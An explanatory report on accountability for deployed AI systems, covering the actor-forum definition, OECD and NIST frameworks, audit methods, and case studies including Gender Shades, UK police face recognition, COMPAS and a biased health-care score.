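# Practical accountability mechanisms for deployed AI systems

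## What accountability means and what it requires

An organisation is accountable for an AI system when it must explain the system's behaviour to someone who can question the organisation, judge it and impose consequences. The systems at issue sort job applicants, score borrowers and help officials decide who receives a benefit. The accountable organisations include developers, which build the systems, and deployers, which use them on or for other people. Companies, legislators, courts and campaigners have tried many ways of holding these organisations accountable, which differ considerably in what they do for the people affected.

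In a hypothetical case, Ana asks her bank for a loan to buy a van. The bank scores her application with a system it licenses from another company. The score is below the bank's cut-off, so a clerk sends her a refusal letter, which does not mention the system. Ana suspects a mistake about a debt she paid off years ago.

She can ring the bank branch, but the staff there see only a score, without reasons. She can complain to head office, which may refer her to the vendor, with whom she has no contract. She can go to a regulator or a court, but there she will need evidence, and the bank and the vendor hold nearly all of it. Her chances depend on whether anyone is obliged to answer her, and on what happens to them if they don't.

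### Actor and forum

Much of the writing on AI takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of the European Union. Bovens wanted to establish whether European officials were accountable to anyone, and complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

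Under this definition, a company that publishes whatever it likes about its products, to no particular audience, is not giving an account, because no specific forum receives the explanation and can question it. Consulting the public before a decision does not count either, because Bovens treats accountability as something that happens after the fact. He allows the obligation to give an account to be legal, informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit.

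Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of punishment. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, but he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone and still get people redress. National audit offices likewise expose waste and then leave parliament to press the minister.

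Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, takes a stricter view than Bovens, arguing that there is no accountability without a sanction because a powerful actor can otherwise refuse to answer. His model is clause 61 of Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that constrained the English king. The barons elected 25 of their number as a forum. Any four of them could take a grievance to the king and claim redress, and the 25 together could enforce the charter by military force. Kun differs from Bovens less than this example suggests, though, since he counts bad publicity among the ways to hold a developer to account.

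Kun sometimes writes as if the AI itself had to answer. But in his description of the process, the forum puts its questions to "a responsible party", which in Ana's case means the bank or the vendor.

### Transparency, responsibility and liability

If the vendor publishes a forty-page description of its scoring system, it is being transparent, but nobody there has to defend the document to anyone, and Ana still has no way to ask why an old debt counted against her. Bovens regards openness as a precondition of accountability, because forums need information, but openness alone doesn't bring scrutiny by a particular forum. There can also be accountability without public transparency. A banking supervisor may question the bank behind closed doors and order it to change the cut-off without the public learning anything.

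Accountability also differs from responsibility and liability. In *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) explains that responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, and liability to the adverse legal implications of what someone did or failed to do. The engineer who gave old debts a heavy weight is causally responsible for the bank refusing Ana, even if nobody ever asks about it. The vendor might be liable and pay Ana to settle her claim without explaining anything. An ombudsman might get the bank to reconsider although it broke no law, in which case the bank would be accountable to Ana without being liable.

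The OECD defines "accountability" more loosely than Bovens does, as the expectation that organisations will ensure their AI systems function properly and demonstrate this, for instance by documenting key decisions or allowing audits. This definition doesn't mention a forum. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished accountability as a virtue, meaning a standard of good conduct, from accountability as a mechanism, meaning an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. The OECD's wording is closer to the virtue, but a bank can be thoroughly conscientious and still leave Ana with nobody to appeal to. The Ada Lovelace Institute's AI research programme, *Ethics and accountability in practice*, uses the mechanism sense, as do the chapters that follow.

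### Five questions

Bovens classifies accountability arrangements by who must answer, to whom, about what conduct, and why the actor feels compelled to answer. Cases involving AI need a slightly different list: who answers, to whom, on what information, who judges, and what follows. The first two questions are his. The third replaces his question about conduct, because a forum often knows which decision it wants explained but lacks the records to assess it. The last two come from the later stages of his scheme. Judging needs its own question because the body that collects the account may leave the verdict to another, as audit offices do.

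| Question | Ana's case |
| --- | --- |
| Who answers? | The bank, the vendor, or neither while each points to the other |
| To whom? | Ana, an ombudsman, a banking supervisor or a court |
| On what information? | The refusal letter, unless someone can obtain the score, the data behind it and the vendor's test results |
| Who judges? | A complaints clerk at the bank, or somebody whom the bank does not employ |
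| What follows? | Nothing, a fresh decision, compensation, a fine or a change to the system |

His question about compulsion survives inside "who answers?". A bank that explains itself out of goodwill can stop when the explanation becomes awkward.

The verdict also depends on the forum. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums. Because each applies its own criteria, the actor faces what he calls "the problem of many eyes". A court would ask whether the bank broke the law in refusing Ana. A supervisor might ask whether the scores predict default, and a consumer group whether poor applicants get a fair hearing. The bank could satisfy the supervisor but not the consumer group. Bovens observes, however, that such groups often lack any power to pass judgement or impose a sanction.

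### Why AI makes the questions hard

Outsiders struggle to find the right person to blame in a large organisation. Bovens calls this "the problem of many hands", because so many people handle a policy that nobody can say who contributed what. Forums can respond by holding to account the person at the top, every member collectively, or each individual for their own share. Courts and administrative bodies often hold the organisation as a whole to account, so they don't have to identify the individuals responsible.

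That shortcut often fails with AI, because the people involved work for different organisations. Ana's bank chose the cut-off, the vendor trained the model, and a third firm may have supplied the record of her debt. In May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought together more than 400 participants to discuss incidents involving what it now calls super intelligence, or SI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the resulting report, lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

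Systems also change after release. Some adapt in use, and developers replace others with new versions. If the vendor retrains its model a month after Ana's refusal, the version that scored her may no longer exist by the time an ombudsman asks for it. NIST advises organisations to monitor their systems continuously and record how much drift from baseline performance they will accept. In *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, Bogen (2025) wants auditors to disclose which version of a system they examined.

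Ana's letter also doesn't mention an AI system. Kun summarises research by Ojewale and colleagues, who reviewed 435 tools for auditing AI and divided an audit into seven stages. In the first, the auditor has to establish that there is an AI system to examine, which is not always clear. If that is hard for a professional auditor, an applicant with only a form letter has little hope of doing it, and she cannot question a system she does not suspect exists.

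The opacity of AI becomes the main obstacle to accountability only after a forum with the power to demand an explanation has received one it cannot understand. Many people would rank opacity first, and Kun does stress that the inner workings of much AI are obscure even to professionals. But Johnson argues in *Algorithmic accountability in the making* that a debate centred on algorithms and their opacity takes too narrow a view of accountability, which is a social practice made up of actors, forums, shared norms and sanctions. Ana's case supports Johnson's view. Even if the scoring system were a formula that a clerk could explain in a minute, she would be just as stuck if no clerk had to explain it.

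### What the main frameworks ask, and whether they bind

Governments have agreed on a fair amount of this in principle. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the OECD revised it in 2023 and 2024. It contains five principles for anyone who develops or operates AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
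- respect for human rights, the rule of law and democratic values such as fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Under the accountability principle, organisations should keep their datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can later analyse an output and respond to an inquiry, and they should manage risk at every phase of a system's life. The transparency principle would help Ana more directly. Under it, organisations should make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, and give people harmed by an output the information they need to challenge it.

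By May 2024, 47 governments, including the United States, had committed to the OECD's AI principles (American National Standards Institute, *OECD Updates AI Principles*, 2024). The principles do not bind the bank. Giardini and Fritz (2024) explain that they are non-binding so that each government can tailor them in its own regulation. Ana can therefore rely on them only where her government has done so.

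In February 2026 the OECD added its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which turns the principles into a procedure for companies. A company writes its commitments into its policies, identifies actual and potential harms, stops or reduces them, tracks the results, communicates its actions, and provides or cooperates in remediation where appropriate. The OECD suggests, for example, that companies assign oversight to senior management, keep an up-to-date registry of their systems, train staff in their duties, and use a questionnaire to pick out new systems that need closer examination. It also matches the first step to related provisions in eighteen other frameworks, from voluntary codes to binding laws such as the European Union's AI Act, but warns that their scope may vary. The guidance, which also rests on voluntary standards, has the backing of every OECD member, 17 partner governments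 and the EU, according to the OECD's *AI risks and incidents*.

The American counterpart is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers setting policies and roles, "map" identifying risks, "measure" assessing them, and "manage" responding to them. More than 240 organisations contributed to the framework over 18 months. NIST's introduction to it, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes it as intended for voluntary use.

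An accompanying playbook gives the detail. NIST suggests that an organisation record the business justification for a system, its training data, its test results, its limitations and the alternatives considered, along with the contact details of the people who worked on it. There should be a plan for incidents, a policy to protect whistleblowers, a way to opt out, and a means for affected people to contest outcomes. To decide which systems deserve most attention, a typical approach is to estimate

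risk ≈ impact × likelihood

and place the result on a scale. The organisation makes both estimates itself and also decides how much risk it will tolerate. Ana's bank could follow the method faithfully, rate a wrongful refusal as a minor harm, and move on.

A voluntary framework also changes with the government that publishes it. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

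The OECD and NIST texts overlap heavily. Both call for named people in charge, records that someone can consult later, attention to risk before and after release, and a way to make complaints. Both fall short on Bovens's test because neither creates a forum with power over a company that ignores the recommendations.

### The tools

An *audit* is a systematic check of a system, or of the organisation running it, against a stated claim, expectation or standard. Organisations commission audits voluntarily, outsiders carry them out uninvited, and some laws require them, as a New York City law does for certain hiring tools.

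*Documentation* includes model cards and system cards. A model card is a published document that describes a model's intended use, test results and limits, and a system card does the same for a whole product. These documents give outsiders a baseline. If the vendor's card rules out small-business loans and the bank uses the model for them, a critic can cite the card. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) finds that such standards make expectations concrete but do not guarantee accountability on their own.

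An *impact assessment* is a written forecast, made before a system is used, of whom it may harm and what the organisation will do about it. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) describes these assessments as promising because they connect an account of harms to a way of identifying who must remedy them. But organisations may default to assessing themselves on narrow technical measures. Canada's federal government scores its assessments and publishes them.

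A *register* is a public list of the AI systems that an organisation or government uses. The private equivalent is an inventory, which NIST recommends so that managers can answer questions such as how many models they are running and how many people those models affect. Ana could learn from a register that a scoring system exists, but not anything about her own score.

*Redress* means correction, compensation or a new decision for someone wronged. In its simplest form, a staff member reviews the system's output and has the authority to override it. Redress is the tool Ana wants, but it depends on several of the others because the reviewer needs records to work from.

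*Training* gives people AI literacy, the knowledge needed to use, oversee or question a system sensibly. The reviewer at Ana's bank needs enough of it to recognise when a score is wrong, and a judge or ombudsman needs enough to follow the bank's explanation.

### Kinds of audit

People use "audit", "assessment" and "evaluation" interchangeably, and Bogen warns that this leads them to expect different things from the same exercise. One person calling for an audit might want a company to show voluntarily that it meets a list of requirements, while another might want evidence for a discrimination case. These purposes need different methods, so it helps to ask who is doing the audit, what they are examining, when, and with what access.

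Who conducts an audit matters because of conflicts of interest. An internal audit, by the organisation itself, can use privileged access and leave a trail of documents for later scrutiny. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) thinks how much an internal audit contributes to accountability depends on the power and independence of the unit that carries it out, and prefers to call a product team's check of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance". An external audit, by an independent outsider, avoids the conflict of interest, but the auditor may see less. Independence comes in degrees, and Bogen's practical test is whether the developer or deployer controls which systems the auditor looks at, which questions the auditor asks, and what becomes public.

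An auditor may examine the model, the product built around it, or the way an organisation governs both. In Ana's case, the vendor's model might predict defaults accurately while the bank sets a needlessly high cut-off and nobody reads the complaints. An audit of the model alone would find nothing wrong. Audits also vary in breadth, and Bogen describes a range from open exploration of possible harms to measuring one harm against a fixed benchmark. Narrow measurements are good at triggering action, because a result above or below a threshold is hard to dismiss, but they miss problems nobody thought to measure. Comparing refusal rates for men and women, for example, would not reveal that the system had the wrong information about Ana's debt.

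Before release, auditors can test how a system handles expected uses and check for rare but serious failures. After release, they can study what the system has done, either once, at intervals or continuously. Diakopoulos notes that outsiders can audit a system before release only if someone tells them about it and either invites them in or is legally required to admit them.

An auditor's access limits what an audit can find. With *black-box access*, an auditor can feed a system inputs and see its outputs, but not its workings. Kun describes a similar, older way of detecting discrimination, in which two testers who differ clearly in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers compare how the landlord treats them over many such visits. An auditor of Ana's bank could submit pairs of applications that differ only in an old debt. *White-box access* adds the model's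 parameters, source code and training procedures. *Outside-the-box access* extends to the surrounding context, including the training data, which the auditor would need to learn whether it was full of errors like the one about Ana.

Auditors do not always need more access to a system. Diakopoulos would match the level of access to the question being asked, while weighing privacy, security and trade secrets. White-box access helps auditors check, for example, whether further training can remove a language model's safeguards. Auditors who cannot query a system directly can create simulated users or ask real users to donate records of their experience, which reflect real conditions better. Audits miss some effects on society because those effects take years to appear or are hard to measure.

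Even after an excellent audit, someone else must decide what to do. Diakopoulos wrote in November 2026 that audits produce information, which forums must then work to understand, use and apply. Kun matches the last stages of an audit, communicating the results and campaigning on them, to the sanction stage of accountability. That somewhat overstates the power of auditors, who can embarrass a company but usually cannot order it to do anything. The quality of an audit affects what a forum can do with it, because a company can attack a sloppy audit's method to avoid discussing the finding. But even if a careful auditor proved that the scoring system mishandled settled debts, Ana's refusal would stand until the bank, an ombudsman or a court reopened it.

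## Gender Shades and other audits by outsiders

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known case where publishing an outside audit seems to have improved the products it criticised. The researchers tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. They named the companies, and within seven months all three had released better versions.

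None of these companies was obliged to respond to the two researchers. If bad publicity was enough to improve their products, a good deal of accountability is possible without new laws. It therefore matters how much of the improvement was due to the audit.

### How the audit worked

Gender Shades audited products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer-vision service. A customer's software sends in a photograph and receives a label, "male" or "female". Buolamwini and Gebru could therefore test all three products with the black-box access that any customer has, without needing the companies' cooperation.

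Gender Shades needed photographs of people whose sex and skin type were known, and the existing collections were unbalanced. In one that the US government released in 2015, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were dark-skinned women. A product could misclassify the sex of all of those women and still be more than 95% accurate on that collection.

So they made their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures, and their governments post the photographs under permissive licences. The six countries have many women in parliament, and their populations are towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Dark-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

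Three people, including the two authors, labelled every portrait, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Gender Shades used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point classification that dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Using two groups made it less likely that a one-point error would put someone in the wrong group. The paper classified people by skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. The labellers judged sex from names, titles and appearance. They used only two labels because the products did, and the paper acknowledged that this leaves out transgender people.

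They ran the portraits through the products in April and May 2017. The error rates were as follows.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that reported only overall accuracy could have hidden this, since the products were right between 87.9% and 93.7% of the time. Splitting the results by sex alone or skin type alone would also have understated the problem. Face++ was most accurate on dark-skinned men and much less accurate on women, especially dark-skinned women.

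The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, which could have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had sharp, consistent portraits of 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned members. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, a disparity that poor photographs can't explain.

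Gender Shades could not establish the cause, though. It suggests that skin colour itself may be only part of the explanation, and that the products may have learned from too few faces with certain features or ways of presenting gender. Checking this would have required the training data, which the companies did not describe.

### Did the publicity work?

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies a copy of the paper with the company names taken out. The *New York Times* reported the results on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers sent the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs about 190 days after it was sent.

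Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits. They added Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition to the police, and Kairos, a small company that had responded publicly to the first audit although it was not in it. The error rates for dark-skinned women were:

| Product | May 2017 | August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
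| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

The companies made this improvement without worsening results for other groups. Overall error rates at the three original companies fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and the rates for lighter-skinned men, which were already low, stayed about the same.

IBM announced an error rate of 3.46% for dark-skinned women on its own replication of the test, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. Because IBM ran the test itself, it could choose which answers to count. It counted only those with a confidence score of at least 99%, whereas the auditors counted every answer.

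The comparison in the table doesn't quite prove that publicity works, although people often treat the re-audit as proof. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), for example, credits the original audit with having "led to fairer AI systems". Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The named companies may also have already been preparing new versions. Even if the audit did prompt the changes, the re-audit can't show how much of the effect came from the press coverage. The companies had received a private warning seven weeks before the coverage, and each knew that rivals were on the list.

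Other evidence strengthens the inference. The largest gains came for the group that the audit had singled out, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. The original audit had named Microsoft and the re-audit had named Amazon, but no auditor had yet examined Clarifai. On guessing sex, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst group was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. If the whole industry had been getting better, Clarifai should have improved too.

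However, Microsoft and Amazon both still had gaps of about 29 points in guessing age, which the earlier audits had not tested, and again did worst on dark-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may repair only what auditors publicly test. Age is harder to guess than sex, so some of that gap may have persisted for technical reasons, and a sample of 80 celebrities is small. But the same pattern appears across companies and tasks, which is hard to explain if the audits had no effect. The audits probably did push the companies to improve, but only on a narrow range of tasks.

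To make its data more varied, IBM assembled a collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to be included. Some people may also prefer that nobody use a product that classifies sex, even if it works equally well for everyone. Civil-rights groups cited the audit in campaigns against selling face recognition to the police. In June 2020, after large protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. The protests surely influenced the timing more than the audit did, but the audit had given campaigners numbers to quote.

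### Face recognition in police hands

Misidentifying someone is usually more serious than mistaking their sex, because it can get them arrested. In 2019 NIST tested how well 189 face-recognition algorithms could tell whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were between 10 and 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

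Some of the most detailed evidence on a system in daily use comes from Britain. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database. The software compares a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. It gives each photograph a similarity score and returns a list of the closest matches. Police can set a minimum score for a photograph to be included.

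*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software, which is made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, the state's measurement institute, ran the test at the Home Office's request. It photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and placed some of the pictures among about 180,000 custody photographs that were balanced by sex and between Asian, Black and white people.

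Without a threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold also returns a list when the suspect is not in the database, and everyone on that list is the wrong person. With the threshold at 0.9, the software returned no false matches, but it found the right person only 91.9% of the time. With the threshold at 0.8, when the person in the picture was not in the database, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

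The people at risk are those whose custody photographs resemble a suspect. The exact rates are uncertain because the volunteers included only 60 Black women, and pictures from real crimes are often lower in quality than those in the test. But the differences were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them.

The Home Office replied that a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every match, and that these safeguards had always been in place. It had also bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. In a companion *Summary* (2025), the Home Office reported that the laboratory had found settings at which the new algorithm was accurate and showed no significant differences between groups. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when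 5.9 was available, and that the company said its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias.

Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, from documents that it and the *Guardian* saw, that the bias had been known for over a year. Police forces had successfully argued against a measure that addressed it, because the measure gave them fewer potential suspects. The laboratory's figures show why they might object, since a stricter threshold loses true matches along with false ones. But the forces weighed that trade-off without involving the people whose photographs they were searching.

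In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, quoted its deputy head as calling it disappointing that nobody had told the office about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards, though it knew of no individual harmed by the bias.

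An inspection requested by the Home Office then tested the claim about human checks. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s coverage. Some had made too few further enquiries before acting, and in a few cases officers had relied too heavily on the software. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The human checks that were supposed to make this bias harmless were therefore unreliable.

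Bias this large is avoidable. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) used the same volunteers to test Corsight software that scans live video. The police's summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, reports no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds the testers considered for operational use. A test on a few hundred people can miss small differences, but this one would have detected gaps like those in the older system. It is therefore of little use to say that face recognition is biased, or that it no longer is, without specifying the product, version and threshold.

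Most of this is known because the Home Office paid for the test and handed over the software. The minister Sarah Jones explained in *Police* (2025), a written answer to parliament, that it did so to let forces assure themselves that they were meeting their legal duty to consider equality. An outsider could not have run those searches on the police's system. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) has since announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology.

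### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

The makers of the face products could hardly defend a 35% error rate for dark-skinned women. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, audited a score called COMPAS in 2016, and the score's vendor had a stronger defense.

COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and courts have used it in decisions about bail and sentencing. ProPublica used public-records requests to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

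The vendor, Northpointe, disputed the standard, arguing that a fair score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Among people whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, roughly the same share of Black and white defendants reoffended, so a judge who relied on that rating would be right about equally often for both groups.

An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Groups A and B each have 100 defendants, of whom 50 in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. In each group, a tool flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

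| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Everyone flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged but will not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| All who will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

The tool is fair by Northpointe's standard, because its flags are right 60% of the time in both groups, but badly unfair by ProPublica's, because among people who will never reoffend, the tool is four times as likely to flag someone in group A as someone in group B.

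No one has cheated here. The result follows from arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *c* and *v* both at 0.6, this comes to 0.4 × *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.4 for group A and 0.1 for group B. If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups but the groups reoffend at different rates, their rates of wrongful flags must differ, unless the tool is perfect or catches nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship soon after the dispute, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a similar result.

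Someone therefore has to choose between the two measures of fairness. A court could lower group A's rate of wrongful flags to 10% by requiring a higher score to flag its members, but it would then miss more of that group's reoffenders and treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. A judge who wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend has reason to side with Northpointe, while defendants who will not reoffend have reason to side with ProPublica.

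The arithmetic also depends on reoffending rates taken from court records, which show charges rather than crimes. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will appear to reoffend more. A tool can meet Northpointe's standard on such records and still pass on the effects of unequal policing.

The problem for accountability is that no forum had settled on a standard before the audit. The journalists had enough information to challenge the vendor, but the vendor responded by answering a different question. Nobody with authority over both had to decide which of them was right.

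### A health-care score that predicted cost

The third well-known audit found a different kind of mistake, one that public records would probably not have revealed. American health systems use commercial software to identify patients with complex needs who should get extra help, such as more attention from nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used program. Data from inside a large hospital let them compare the score the program gave each patient with the cost of the patient's care and the patient's actual health.

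At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. This happened because the developers had trained the software to predict future health-care costs as a stand-in for need. If two patients have equally bad diabetes but one cannot easily get to a doctor, that patient runs up smaller bills, so the software predicts smaller future bills and gives a lower score. Black patients in the United States more often have poor access to care, and the software treated their lower costs as a sign of better health.

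Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked only the accuracy of those predictions would have passed it. The flaw was using cost as the target, and the researchers could detect it only because they had medical records to compare with the bills. When ProPublica audited COMPAS, it could compare scores with later charges, but it had neither the vendor's formula nor any record of crimes that the police never discovered.

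The vendor also responded differently from Northpointe. After the researchers contacted it, the company repeated the analysis on its own national data on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. They then worked together on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which cut the bias by 84%, a figure that Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* also reports. The paper did not name the company, but the press identified it as Optum, which told reporters that its tools should never replace a doctor's judgement. That advice is reasonable, but a doctor who sees only a low score has no particular reason to reassess the patient.

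This was a good outcome, but it depended on goodwill. The 84% reduction was measured in a joint experiment, which does not establish what every hospital then installed. Patients also had no way to find out from the study whether the old score had passed them over.

### What outsiders need and cannot compel

What each audit could establish depended a good deal on access. Anyone could query the face products, which let the researchers measure their errors but not explain them. The journalists in Florida relied on a public-records law, which would not have given them data from a private lender such as Ana's bank. The health researchers saw the most and came closest to identifying a cause, but they needed a hospital willing to share its data, and an institution that grants access once can refuse it later.

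Outside auditors also need legal protection. Testing a website may mean creating fictitious users or collecting data automatically, and many companies forbid both in their terms of service. For years American researchers worried that breaking such terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test job sites for discrimination using invented profiles, and a federal court held that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not violate the act. The Supreme Court narrowed the act's scope further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

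That removed much of the criminal risk, but a company can still sue for breach of contract or block the auditors' access. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying political advertising through adverts that volunteers saw and passed on. Raji and Buolamwini point to a way to avoid some of these problems. The face audits used each product as a paying developer would, for the purpose the company advertised, which gave lawyers less to object to. Auditors can't do that with a system that nobody sells to the public, like the one that scored Ana.

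The COMPAS dispute shows the value of a stated standard. If a court or legislature had said beforehand which errors mattered most, Northpointe would have had to defend its score by that standard. Auditors should state a standard themselves, but a company is free to prefer another. Laws that require audits can settle which standard applies by specifying the measure in advance, though the measure may be a poor one.

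Even with all three, an outside auditor cannot make a company disclose its training data, say whom its errors have harmed, or keep the product available for another test. When IBM left the face-recognition market in 2020, it switched off the service that Buolamwini and Gebru had examined, so nobody outside the company can now check whether the remaining 17% error rate for dark-skinned women ever came down.

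## Model cards, system cards and internal review

AI developers have most of the information that outside auditors lack, including training data, earlier versions of the system and internal test results. Some developers publish part of this information, and some employ staff to check products before release. Researchers, many of them at Google and Microsoft, designed the standard forms for these disclosures and reviews, hoping that engineers would catch problems earlier if they had to document their work.

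### Datasheets and model cards

In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes the same for data used to train and test models. Its questions fall into seven groups, covering why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Creators have to state, for example, whether the data contain known errors, and whether the people in them consented and can withdraw that consent.

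Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also opposed filling in datasheets automatically, because they wanted creators to think about the questions before collecting data. A datasheet for the debt records behind Ana's score might have warned the vendor that the records often don't show when a borrower has paid. But Gebru and colleagues cautioned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

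*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a companion document for the trained model. A model card is one or two pages long and has nine parts. Its main purpose is to report results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as young women, as Gender Shades did. Here is a card for an invented loan-scoring model, like one Ana's bank might license.

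| Part | What the vendor writes |
| --- | --- |
| Model details | Version 3.2, March 2026. Estimates the chance that a borrower will fall three months behind within two years. |
| Intended use | Helping bank staff decide on personal loans. Not for business loans, and not for refusing anyone without human review. |
| Factors | Accuracy may vary with age, sex, income and length of credit history. Tested for age and sex only. |
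| Metrics | Share of reliable borrowers whom the model scores below 600, the suggested cut-off. |
| Evaluation data | 40,000 loans that three banks made in 2022 and 2023. |
| Training data | Confidential. About 1.2 million older loans from the same banks. |
| Quantitative analyses | Men over 30: 8%. Women over 30: 9%. Men under 30: 12%. Women under 30: 19%. |
| Ethical considerations | A wrongful refusal can push someone towards a more expensive lender. Records of past debts may contain errors. |
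| Caveats and recommendations | Not tested on people with settled debts. Banks should check the cut-off on their own customers. |

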